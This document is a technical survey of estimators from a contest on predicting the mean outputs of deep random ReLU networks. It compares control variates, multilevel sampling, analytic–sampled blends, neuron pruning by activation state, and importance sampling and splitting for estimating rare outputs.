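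Team Puffi use layer 9, with the complete Kerdock set of 66,048 directions as inputs. Their analytic calculation tracks the means, the full covariance matrix and a selection of third- and fourth-order cumulants. Ten fitted coefficients per layer, 90 across the nine layers, correct the errors caused by keeping only this selection. At layer 9, the calculation's MSE was about half that of Wu and colleagues' cumulant propagation at order $K = 3$. The estimator then fits the ridge regression on 18,432 of the directions and subtracts 75% of the predicted error.

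Turning off only this last step isolates the control's effect. On 50 networks, the control lowered the final MSE from $3.11 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.56 \times 10^{-7}$, a reduction of 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%). It improved 34 networks and made the other 16 worse. Team Puffi had already used these networks during development, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. jamesrahenry's first survey of the contest had put the gain at a factor of about 2, based on the team's forum notes, but the controlled test supports a factor of only 1.21. The Kerdock directions have no error at degrees up to 5, so there is less error left for a control at layer 9 to remove.

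Liston's entry goes much deeper, to layer 22, and tries to correct the centre. Its analytic calculation tracks the covariance matrix and parts of the third and fourth cumulants up to layer 18, then switches to formulas that assume normality and take less compute. A recurrent neural network with 51,842 parameters then predicts the centre's error. It moves through the layers in order, using the same parameters at each, and passes its earlier predictions forward through the estimated network's weights. Liston trained it on random networks, 15,000 in an earlier stage and 3,200 in the final stages, each with reference means from 320,000 forward passes. The entry runs 6,000 to 8,600 whitened antithetic samples and subtracts 60% of the difference it carries to the output.

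Liston tested the recurrent network's contribution on 20 networks, trying a few strengths for each centre:

| Samples | MSE without the layer-22 control | Best MSE, analytic centre alone | Best MSE, corrected centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $5.96 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.48 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0.10$ | $4.54 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0.55$ |
| 60,000 | $3.18 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.18 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0$ | $2.57 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\gamma = 0.40$ |

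Correcting the centre lowered the MSE by 17% at 30,000 samples and 19% at 60,000. At 60,000 samples, the uncorrected centre was so inaccurate relative to the sampling error that the best strength was zero. Even with the corrected centre, the best strength fell as the sample grew. These results match the error formula. The exact percentages are uncertain because the panel has only 20 networks and Liston picked the best strengths on those same networks.

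| | hyojun_kwon | Team Puffi | Liston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control layer | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Strength $\gamma$ | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Gain measured | variance 2.39 times lower with the control | MSE 17.6% lower with the control | MSE 17–19% lower with the corrected centre |
| Official MSE | $2.57 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.89 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.22 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Share of budget | 11% | 48% | 11% |
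| Score | $2.90 \times 10^{-7}$ | $0.91 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.33 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The scores also depend on the choice of inputs and on compute savings such as skipping inactive neurons, so they don't rank the controls.

A better centre can also take too much compute. When Liston moved to the layer-22 control with the corrected centre, the official MSE fell by 22.5% but the score improved by only 1.3%, because the extra analytic work raised the compute from 10.0% to 12.7% of the budget. In an earlier version with a control at layer 8, a more accurate analytic centre lowered the MSE by 29.5% but made the score 16.6% worse.

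### Why the centre can't come from the same samples

The control works by comparing the sampled mean at layer $k$ with a centre that doesn't share its error. This is why the samples aren't used to improve the centre, even though their mean is unbiased. If the centre were the sampled mean itself, the difference would be zero and so would the correction.

A partial dependence causes a partial loss. Suppose the centre picks up a fraction $\theta$ of the sampling error, so that $a = \mu^{(k)} + \delta + \theta\varepsilon$. The difference becomes

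$$\bar{h}^{(k)} - a = (1-\theta)\,\varepsilon - \delta.$$

The useful signal shrinks by a factor of $1-\theta$ while the centre's error stays the same. Raising $\gamma$ to compensate would amplify that error.

(Fitting $B$ on the same samples is much less of a problem, because the bias from fitted coefficients shrinks as $1/N$.)

Liston therefore withheld the difference between the sampled and analytic means from the recurrent network, but five of the network's 16 inputs per neuron still came from the samples, including their variance and third and fourth cumulants. These inputs contained much information about the error in the sampled mean. In a later test on 48 networks, with eight independent batches of samples for each, the random part of the learned correction had a correlation of 0.885 with the sampling error at layer 22. As a result, the share of the output's sampling variance that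 the control could explain dropped from 66.9% to 42.5%.

Averaging the learned correction over the eight batches removed most of this dependence and lowered the MSE by a further 22.6%. A contest entry can't do this, because the extra batches would count towards its compute budget. The correction still helped overall in the earlier test, because it removed more of the centre's error than it lost in signal. The centres in the other two entries don't have this problem, because they use fitted coefficients but no samples from the network being estimated.

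### Sampling the centre separately

A separate set of samples would give a centre that is unbiased and independent of the main sample's error. This only makes sense if the control takes less compute than the output, because otherwise the extra samples would be better used on the output. Multilevel, multifidelity and approximate control variate methods develop this idea. They come from engineering and finance, where people often have an accurate but slow simulation and faster, cruder ones.

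Let $f$ be the full model and $g$ a cheaper one. The two-level estimator runs both on $N$ inputs and runs $g$ alone on further inputs, for a total of $M$:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^N f(X^{(r)}) - \beta\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^N g(X^{(r)}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^M g(X^{(r)})\right).$$

The two averages of $g$ have the same expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$, however crude $g$ is. If $f$ and $g$ have correlation $\rho$, the best $\beta$ gives

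$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = V\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{N} + \frac{\rho^2}{M}\right).$$

The first term is the variance that an exact control variate would leave. The second is the price of estimating the centre.

Suppose one run of $g$ takes a fraction $r$ of the compute of one run of $f$. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget then gives

$$\frac{M}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\rho^2)\,r}}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{r}\right)^2}.$$

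A surrogate model that takes 1% of the full model's compute and has a correlation of 0.95 with it reduces the variance by a factor of 6 for the same total compute, with about 30 surrogate runs for every full one. If the correlation is 0.5, the surrogate must take less than about 7% of the full model's compute to reduce the variance at all, and at 0.2 it must take less than about 1%.

Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Michael Giles introduced in 2008 for simulating random processes in finance, fixes $\beta = 1$ and uses a whole sequence of models $f_0, \dots, f_J$, from the crudest to the most accurate:

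$$\mathbb{E}[f_J] = \mathbb{E}[f_0] + \sum_{j=1}^J \mathbb{E}[f_j - f_{j-1}].$$

Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates each term of its telescoping sum with its own samples, and the best number of samples for a term is proportional to $\sqrt{V_j/c_j}$, where $V_j$ is that term's variance and $c_j$ its compute per sample. Typically, the models solve the same equation with smaller and smaller time steps. Successive solutions become almost identical, so the differences that take the most compute have little variance and need few samples. Multifidelity Monte Carlo allows models of different kinds and chooses the coefficients from their correlations. Approximate control variates generalise this by letting the models share inputs in other patterns.

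A random network doesn't come with such a sequence of models. One way to reduce the compute is to replace each $256 \times 256$ weight matrix with a product of two thinner matrices, which keeps only its strongest directions. This takes as much compute as the original matrix if 128 directions are kept, and half as much if 64 are kept. But a random matrix's squared size is spread over many directions, and the strongest 64 hold only about 62% of the total. That loss recurs at every layer. hyojun_kwon found that such approximations had correlations of 0.4 to 0.9 with the true activations at layer 1, and only 0.06 to 0.21 at layer 32. The two-level estimator was worse than plain Monte Carlo at every size tested.

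hyojun_kwon also tried levels that sample the first $k$ layers and use analytic formulas for the rest. Combining them at random removes the bias, but the result had roughly 18 to 25 times the variance of plain Monte Carlo. Sampling a single layer already brought in about half of the full sampling variance, while the bias hardly fell until $k$ passed about 24.

### Running only the first layers

The middle-layer control suggests another cheap model, which is the network's own first $k$ layers. Estimating their mean by sampling requires only $k/L$ of a full forward pass per input, and the $N$ full passes provide their layer-$k$ activations for free. The total compute is therefore proportional to $N(1-r) + Mr$ with $r = k/L$. Writing $R^2$ for the share of variance that the control explains, the best allocation gives

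$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{(1-R^2)(1-r)} + \sqrt{R^2\,r}\right)^2} \qquad \text{if } R^2 > r.$$

If $R^2$ is smaller than $r$, it is best to take no extra samples. So this method helps only if the first $k$ layers explain a larger fraction of the output's variance than the fraction of the compute they use.

Estimating the centre from independent samples gives a limited gain. hyojun_kwon reports variance reduction factors of 1.37 at layer 2, 1.11 at layer 8 and 0.84 at layer 28, using a formula that estimates the centre only from its own separate samples. Given the correlations implied by those figures, also using the main samples to estimate the centre would raise the factors to about 1.44, 1.28 and 1.04. The penultimate layer would gain a factor of 110 if its centre were known exactly, but less than 1% with a sampled centre, because sampling its mean takes almost as much compute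 as sampling the output.

With better samplers, the condition seems to fail. In Liston's tests with nearly exact centres, the control at layer 13 removed 19% of the error after 41% of the layers, and the control at layer 24 removed 45% after 75%. These shares could be somewhat too low, because the control strengths may not have been the best ones. Kellen Heraty tried the same idea with the Kerdock directions. jamesrahenry reports that the correlation grew more slowly with depth than the compute did, so the method gave no net benefit.

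For independent samples, hyojun_kwon's analytic centre gained a factor of 2.05 at layer 8, compared with at most 1.28 for a sampled centre. But the sampled centre has no bias floor, so its gain is the same at any budget. With the values in the earlier table, the analytic centre's gain would fall below 1.28 at about 130,000 samples, twice what the contest's first phase allowed.

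## Averaging and splicing analytic and sampled estimates

An analytic calculation that stops at a middle layer can supply the mean of a control variate. If it continues to the output, it gives a second estimate of the means that sampling estimates. The simplest hybrid is a weighted average of the two estimates. Other hybrids sample most of the layers and calculate the last analytically, shift the sampled activations towards analytic values along the way, or use the calculation only to decide which neurons need sampling.

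### The best weight

Give the analytic estimate weight $w$ and the sampled estimate weight $1-w$. If their errors are $e_a$ and $e_s$, the average has error $we_a + (1-w)e_s$. Let $A$ and $B$ be the MSEs of the analytic and sampled estimates, and let $C$ be the mean of the product $e_ae_s$ (so $C$ is not the compute budget here). Squaring the error and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) = w^2A + (1-w)^2B + 2w(1-w)C.$$

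This is a parabola in $w$, and its lowest point is at

$$w^* = \frac{B-C}{A+B-2C}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(w^*) = \frac{AB-C^2}{A+B-2C}.$$

The best average is more accurate than either estimate whenever $C$ is smaller than both $A$ and $B$. A much less accurate estimate can therefore improve a good one if their errors are nearly unrelated.

With an unbiased sampler, they are. For a given network the analytic error is a fixed number, while the sampling error averages to zero over repeated draws, so the expected value of $C$ is zero. The formulas then simplify to

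$$w^* = \frac{B}{A+B}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(w^*) = (1-w^*)\,B.$$

So the best weighted average lowers the sampler's MSE by a fraction equal to the weight on the analytic estimate, e.g. by 2% if that weight is 2%.

### A blend from Phase 2

The entry in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, submission 328274, averages covariance propagation with 4,038 whitened antithetic passes. On the 100 public Phase 2 networks, which have width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers, the results were:

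| Estimate | Analytic weight | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler alone | 0 | $1.074 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Best average | 0.734 | $3.040 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Submitted average | 0.75 | $3.044 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Covariance propagation alone | 1 | $4.050 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The sampler's MSE was 2.65 times that of covariance propagation, and the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.038. That makes $C = 0.038\sqrt{AB} = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the formula gives

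$$w^* = \frac{10.74 - 0.25}{4.05 + 10.74 - 0.50} = 0.734.$$

The entrant had fixed the weight at 0.75 before running the full test. This weight was only 0.1% worse than the best one, and the blend cut the MSE of covariance propagation by 24.8%. The cut on the first eight networks had been 32%, so a small test had again overstated a method's benefit. Using the true answers to choose a separate weight for each network would have lowered the MSE by only another 1.7%.

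The entrant suggests that the correlation is low because one estimate's error is mostly bias and the other's is mostly noise, but *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* labels this explanation unvalidated. The explanation hardly needs experimental support, because the error of any nearly unbiased sampler has an expected correlation close to zero with the error of any fixed estimate. The measured 0.038 may well be chance, since the errors of a network's outputs are mostly correlated with one another.

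The 24.8% figure compares methods that used different amounts of compute. Covariance propagation alone used 2.4% of the budget, and the blend used 9.3%. Both get the same compute discount in the contest's scoring, because the discount stops increasing below 10% of the budget.

### Why the analytic weight falls as samples increase

Write $V$ for the sampler's variance per pass and $b^2$ for the squared bias of the analytic estimate. Then $B = V/N$ and $A = b^2$, and with $C = 0$ the formulas become

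$$w^* = \frac{N_0}{N+N_0}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}(w^*) = \frac{V}{N+N_0}, \qquad N_0 = \frac{V}{b^2}.$$

The analytic estimate is thus equivalent to a fixed number of extra samples, $N_0$. It is worth computing if $N_0$ is larger than the number of samples that could be drawn with the same compute. In the Phase 2 blend, $N_0$ is about 10,700 passes, and the compute used for covariance propagation would have been enough for about 1,360.

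This test doesn't depend on the total budget, but the size of the benefit does. The table extends the Phase 2 figures to larger samples, assuming uncorrelated errors and a sampling error that falls as $1/N$.

| Samples | Best analytic weight | MSE, sampling alone | MSE, best average | MSE, weight fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,038 | 0.73 | $1.07 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.94 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.95 \times 10^{-6}$ |
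| 16,000 | 0.40 | $2.71 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.62 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.45 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 64,000 | 0.14 | $6.78 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.81 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.32 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 256,000 | 0.04 | $1.69 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.63 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.29 \times 10^{-6}$ |

If the analytic estimate has bias $b$ and a fixed weight $w$, the mean squared error of the blend cannot fall below $w^2b^2$, however many samples are drawn. At 64,000 samples, the blend with $w = 0.75$ would be 3.4 times worse than sampling alone.

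trim_qewas ran into this problem. Constants tuned for the original sample size made the hybrid look as if it had a bias floor, which disappeared after re-fitting them at each size. The hybrid uses its analytic calculation both in an average and as a correction to the samples. With 1, 8 and 64 times the original samples, the best strength of the analytic correction was 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If the gain over sampling alone is $1 + N_0/N$, as for a simple average, the gain of 4.24 at the original size predicts 1.41 and 1.05 at the larger ones, close to the measured 1.47 and 1.09.

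The final average in trim_qewas's Phase 1 entry shows how little a weak analytic estimate adds. The analytic part alone had an MSE of $2.34 \times 10^{-5}$, and the sampling part alone had $1.92 \times 10^{-6}$. The formula predicts $1.78 \times 10^{-6}$ for their best average, and the official grader measured $1.81 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 6% lower than the sampling part alone. The analytic calculation took about 6% of the entry's compute, so including it in the average was barely worth the compute.

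### Sampling 31 layers and calculating the last

Splicing uses each method for a different part of the network. The entry in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), by the contestant radiant-allomancer, samples the first 31 layers and calculates the last:

1. Run about 5,500 lattice points through 31 layers, and compute the mean and covariance of the activations there.
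2. Move the mean 5% and the covariance 10% of the way towards the values from covariance propagation.
3. Multiply by the last weight matrix to get each final pre-activation's mean and standard deviation, and put them into the ReLU formula for a normal distribution.
4. Correct the result for skewness and kurtosis measured from the samples, then apply a small regression fitted in advance on 200 other networks.

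The attraction of step 3 is that the formula averages over the last ReLU exactly, if the pre-activation is normal. But there is very little noise to remove. Take a neuron whose pre-activation is standard normal. The sample average of its activation has variance $0.341/N$. The formula avoids that average but needs the pre-activation's mean and standard deviation, which also come from the samples. Their errors give the formula's answer a variance of

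$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4\pi}\right) = \frac{0.330}{N}.$$

These two terms are the variances at Hermite degrees 1 and 2, so the splice removes only the 3% of the variance at higher degrees. For a neuron that is almost always on, it removes nothing, because the ReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged. The share is larger for neurons that are usually off, but those have little variance. The formula also introduces a bias wherever the pre-activation isn't normal. amalgonim measured that bias at $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is several times the total MSE of a good sampler at full budget.

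Henry (2026; contestant jamesrahenry), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tested the calculated last layer in a different sampler, which used 8,192 Sobol points. On identical samples from 100 new networks, replacing the plain sample mean with the last-layer formula multiplied the MSE by 1.35 and improved the estimate on only one network. Adding skewness and kurtosis corrections reduced the factor to 1.007, with an improvement on 27 networks. The splice still had a slightly higher MSE after most of its bias was gone, as one would expect when it can remove only a few per cent of the variance.

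radiant-allomancer's own development history fits this. The first version, with independent inputs, had an MSE of $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas simply averaging 5,500 independent outputs would give about $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$. The lattice and several rounds of corrections brought it down to $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Averaging the outputs of a good lattice of the same size, with a gain of 1.7, would give about $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$, so the corrections seem mainly to have repaired the damage from the splice.

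More samples would not have helped much. Doubling the compute of a late version lowered its MSE by 21% instead of the 50% expected if all the error were sampling noise, which implies that about 59% of the MSE came from bias. If a lattice's sampling error falls faster than $1/N$, bias accounts for a larger share.

According to the write-up, the entry scores 6.3 times better than plain Monte Carlo, but this comparison uses a plain Monte Carlo score of $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, which matches the contest's 8-layer networks. In the grader's own run at 32 layers, plain Monte Carlo scores $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$. jamesrahenry reports that the entry scored $4.98 \times 10^{-7}$ after the contest's regrade, so the real factor is 1.3. amalgonim's lattice sampler scored $2.09 \times 10^{-7}$ without a calculated last layer.

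Henry also tried sampling the few directions along which a deep network's final activations mostly vary and calculating the rest analytically. On 50 new networks, the analytic estimate had more error than the sampler in every direction, by a factor of 1.3 in the leading direction and 5 to 6 in the minor ones. Even a perfect calculation in the minor directions would have removed only 1.7% of the sampler's error. Where the two errors are close, as in the leading direction, averaging would use both estimates instead of discarding one.

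### Repairing the sampled activations in flight

After each layer, the sampled inputs have become a cloud of activation vectors. The cloud's mean and spread contain sampling error, and a repair moves them towards analytic values before the next layer. For neuron $i$, a full repair replaces every sampled activation $h_i$ with

$$h_i' = \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i}{\hat\sigma_i}\,(h_i - \hat\mu_i),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ are the sampled mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the analytic ones. A partial repair closes only a fraction of each gap.

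andrei_bulzan's submission 327801 uses repairs whose strength depends on how far the analytic values can be trusted. It runs the complete Kerdock set of directions through the network and, as jamesrahenry describes it, intervenes at four points:

- **Layer 1:** a full repair, because the mean and spread of every neuron are known exactly.
- **Layer 2:** 8.75% of the gap in the mean and 11.25% of the gap in the spread.
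- **Layer 4:** a correction to the shape of the distribution.
- **Last layer:** a 1.9% pull of the mean pre-activation towards an analytic estimate, before the ReLU.

The last pull is equivalent to averaging with a weight of 1.9% on the analytic estimate, so it should lower the MSE by at most about 1.9%. The pull and a single scale factor for all outputs together gained 1.37% in a cross-validated test and added no counted compute. Nobody has published a separate figure for the earlier repairs. The entry's official MSE was $2.21 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.42 \times 10^{-7}$ for skye_nygaard's entry, which used the same directions. This suggests that all the repairs together lowered the MSE by roughly 10%.

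Stronger repairs increase the error. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* reports that when radiant-allomancer pulled the cloud's mean towards covariance propagation after every ReLU, the MSE rose by a factor of 4 to 9. Even a 5% pull gave an MSE of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$. After 31 such pulls, only $0.95^{31} \approx 20\%$ of an early difference between the cloud and the analytic values remains, so the cloud ends up close to the analytic answer, including its bias. The same 5% pull did no harm when the entry applied it just once, before the last layer.

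Henry measured the difference between bias and noise in a hybrid that works the other way round. It propagates means and covariances analytically and takes its corrections for non-normality from 4,096 samples. Smoothing those sampled corrections removed $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of variance from the output but added $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ of squared bias, about 16 times as much. Random errors at different layers partly cancel, while a consistent bias builds up. (The hybrid had an official MSE of $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Plain Monte Carlo would reach about $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$ with the same number of FLOPs.)

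Correcting samples to match exact statistics can also increase the error. ely2sh adjusted the first-layer cloud of a Kerdock-type set to match the exact mean and covariance for normal inputs, and the MSE rose by a factor of 2.65. Correcting only the mean had helped slightly. ely2sh thinks the error rose because changing the covariance pushes sampled points across the boundaries where later neurons switch on.

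Input length may be part of the reason. These directions have a squared length of 255.5, which is right for estimating a mean output. Raising the covariance to match the normal value of 256 can make later activations about 0.1% too large. A 0.1% error in every output would add nearly $10^{-6}$ to the MSE, more than the increase that ely2sh measured. jamesrahenry reports a similar pattern in submission 327651, where a covariance correction helped an earlier sampler but hurt once the inputs had a fixed length.

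### Sorting neurons to save compute

An analytic estimate can also guide the sampling without contributing to the answer. Deep in these networks, many neurons are effectively always on or always off. trim_qewas found that every first-layer neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, but only about half are in the middle of a 32-layer network, and 31% at the last layer. Sampling can skip multiplying by the outputs of always-off neurons and applying the ReLU to always-on ones.

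Team SOX built submission 319341 on this idea, described in *Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*. A cheap analytic pass estimates each pre-activation's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and sorts the neurons by $\alpha = \mu/\sigma$:

- **Always off** ($\alpha < -3$): remove the neuron from the network.
- **Always on** ($\alpha > 3$): replace its ReLU with a straight line in the last two layers.
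- **Uncertain** (in between): sample it in full.

A small pilot run checks the neurons near the cut-offs. Under a normal distribution, a neuron at $\alpha = -3$ fires on 0.13% of inputs and has a mean activation of $0.0004\,\sigma$, so setting it to zero changes very little. In the last two layers, the straight lines let the program combine weight matrices and work with averages instead of individual samples. The program also sorts neurons by how often they fire and groups inputs with similar numbers of active neurons, so it can skip many of the remaining zeros.

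The entry had an MSE of $2.18 \times 10^{-7}$ and a score of $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 4.2 times better than plain Monte Carlo. The inputs are antithetic Sobol points, so part of this gain comes from the sampler.

Sorting saves compute, which can be used to draw more samples or get a better score multiplier, but it doesn't directly remove sampling error. jamesrahenry reports Team SOX's finding that always-on neurons carry 74.4% of the squared error at the last layer. The ReLUs of these neurons add no difficulty, but the neurons pass on error from earlier layers.

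Several later entries adopted the method. *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs* removes a neuron only if it never fired in 1,024 pilot inputs. ely2sh also used 1,024 pilot inputs and kept every neuron that fired more than once. Its version saved about 8.3% of the compute and changed the MSE by only 0.07%.

Removing neurons that fire occasionally is another matter. ely2sh raised the pilot threshold on ten networks while keeping all 65,536 main inputs:

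| Threshold (firings in 1,024 pilot runs) | Average width kept | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214.7 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 8 | 204.6 | at most $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 16 | 199.3 | $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 32 | 192.4 | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 64 | 184.3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |

At a threshold of 16, the network was 7.2% narrower than at a threshold of 1 but had 2.08 times the MSE. The compute for a matrix multiplication is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so the narrower network uses about 14% less compute, but its MSE multiplied by its compute is still 1.8 times as large. The same trade-off appeared in Kellen Heraty's entry, where jamesrahenry reports that a looser threshold saved 2.3% of the arithmetic and raised the MSE by 13.3%.

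The damage is so large because it is all bias. Activations are never negative, so every removal lowers a mean, and the errors carry through the remaining layers no matter how many samples are drawn afterward. Under a normal distribution, a neuron that fires on 1.6% of inputs (16 in 1,024) has a mean activation of about $0.006\,\sigma$, roughly 15 times the mean at Team SOX's cut-off.

Adding the removed neurons' average activations back as constants corrects much of this. andrei_bulzan's entry does this and narrows its later layers to 232, 216 and finally 200 neurons, and its MSE stays near $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The comparison with ely2sh's table is only rough, because the two entries choose neurons differently and andrei_bulzan's keeps its early layers at full width.

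Sorting relies on neurons that rarely switch, and Team SOX warns that the method doesn't transfer easily to other architectures. Even among random networks, it should save less in Phase 2, where the networks have only 16 layers and fewer neurons have settled into one state.

### Choosing a use for an imperfect estimate

Averaging helps when the analytic and sampling errors are of similar size, as they were in the Phase 2 blend, but does almost nothing when one is far smaller. In Phase 1, covariance propagation had an MSE of $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and the best complete Kerdock entries about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the ideal analytic weight was about 0.2%, and averaging could reduce the MSE by only about the same percentage. A mid-network control can still help in that case, because the analytic values are more accurate at an early layer than at the output.

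A splice relies entirely on the formula from some layer onwards, so the formula's bias must be smaller than the noise it removes. This holds at the first layer, where the averages are exact, but not at the last layer of these networks. Repairs can use less accurate values because their strength is adjustable, but they should be weak wherever the values are approximate and should not be applied at every layer.

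Sorting neurons into classes tolerates the largest analytic errors. Covariance propagation overestimates the final means of a 32-layer network by about 0.8%, which is a large error in a final estimate but would hardly ever change a neuron's class. A few pilot samples can catch most mistakes, and wrongly classing a neuron as uncertain only wastes some compute.

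## Importance sampling and the estimation of rare outputs

Plain Monte Carlo usually returns zero when the target is the probability of a rare output, because hardly any input contributes to it, whereas nearly every input contributes to the means that the previous methods estimate. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change.

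### Why plain sampling fails below 1/N

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the network produces the output of interest and 0 otherwise. The mean of $f$ is then the probability $P$ of that output, and its variance is $P(1-P)$. With $N$ plain samples, the typical error relative to $P$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}.$$

Always guessing zero has a relative error of 100%. Plain Monte Carlo has a larger relative root mean squared error once $P$ falls below $1/(N+1)$, or about $1/N$. For example, if $P$ is a hundredth of $1/N$, about 99% of runs return zero and the rest return at least $100P$, so the root mean squared error is about 1,000% of $P$.

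A run with no hits shows, with 95% confidence, that $P$ is below about $3/N$. But it gives almost no information about how far below, as Wu (2025) points out in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*.

Spreading the inputs more evenly doesn't help much either. Take a neuron with a standard normal pre-activation, and let $f$ be 1 when the pre-activation exceeds a threshold:

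| Threshold | Probability | Variance at Hermite degrees 1–2 | Variance at degrees 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | 8% | 54% |
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.01% | 2% |

Whitening removes the error at degrees 1 and 2. Those degrees account for 97% of the variance for a ReLU but almost none of it for a rare event. Even a set of directions exact up to degree 5 would make little difference at the higher threshold.

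### Importance sampling

Let $p$ be the density of the original inputs and $q$ the density of the distribution we sample from instead, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f(X)] = \int p(x)f(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q[w(X)f(X)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The estimator draws inputs from $q$, multiplies each output by its weight $w$, and averages. It is unbiased as long as $q$ is positive wherever $p(x)f(x)$ isn't zero. Its variance per sample is $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2f^2] - P^2$.

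The ideal proposal is $q^*(x) = p(x)f(x)/P$, the original distribution restricted to inputs that produce the rare output. Every weight then equals $P$, so a single sample gives $P$ exactly. Computing the weights requires already knowing $P$, so nobody can use this proposal directly, but a rough approximation to it can work very well.

For the threshold of 5 in the table, an obvious choice is to shift the pre-activation's distribution to centre it on 5. About half of the samples then exceed the threshold, and the weights are $e^{12.5 - 5z}$. With 1,000 samples, the relative error is 7.5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 600 million samples to achieve the same error.

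That example has one dimension. With 256 independent inputs, the weight is a product of 256 density ratios, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose the proposal makes the standard deviation of every input 10% too large. For one input, this raises the mean squared weight from 1 to 1.0154. For 256 inputs, it raises it to $1.0154^{256} \approx 50$, which cuts the effective sample size by a factor of about 50. If the standard deviations are 20% too large, the factor is about 280,000. A few samples then carry nearly all the weight, and a run that misses them gives an answer that is too low but looks precise. A proposal that is much too narrow is worse, because the weights can have infinite variance.

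A good proposal therefore changes only the directions that matter for the rare output. A common safeguard is to draw a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples from the original distribution and compute the weights using the density of the whole mixture, so that no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$.

Importance sampling helps less with ordinary means, because there is no small region of inputs to concentrate on. WhestBench also scores 256 means together, so one proposal has to work for all of them. Their total variance is lowest when $q$ is proportional to $p(x)\|f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is now the vector of outputs. The contestant who ran the four-point test of the $1/N$ law argued that separate proposals for individual outputs couldn't improve on this. The best proposal over input directions gained a factor of 2.43, well short of what the contestant wanted, so they dropped the idea without building a full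 estimator.

### Multilevel splitting

The other standard method for rare events is multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input comes to the event, such as the pre-activation that has to exceed the threshold. For increasing levels $L_1 < \dots < L_K$, with the last one at the threshold,

$$P = \Pr(s \ge L_1) \times \Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

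The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Run a population of random inputs, and set the level so that a fixed share of them, say a tenth, score above it.
2. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move each copy around at random, in a way that preserves the original input distribution, and reject any move that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the threshold, then multiply the shares together.

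With 1,000 inputs per level, a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes nine levels. If the moved copies were independent, the relative error would be

$$\sqrt{9 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 28\%,$$

which plain Monte Carlo would need about 12 billion samples to match. Real copies stay correlated with one another unless they take many steps, and each step requires a forward pass, so the true cost is considerably higher than 9,000 passes.

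Splitting is easy to set up for normal inputs, because replacing $x$ with $ax + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is a fresh normal input and $a$ is between 0 and 1, preserves their distribution exactly. Splitting is harder for text, which has no equivalent of a small random step.

### Wu and Hilton's comparison on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with analytic extrapolation on language models with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), give every possible next token a score called a logit, and output the token with the highest logit. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular target token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions in which every token is drawn independently.

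The targets had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which Wu and Hilton measured with $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) runs. They allowed each method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs. With so few, plain sampling has about an even chance of never producing an output whose probability is $10^{-5}$.

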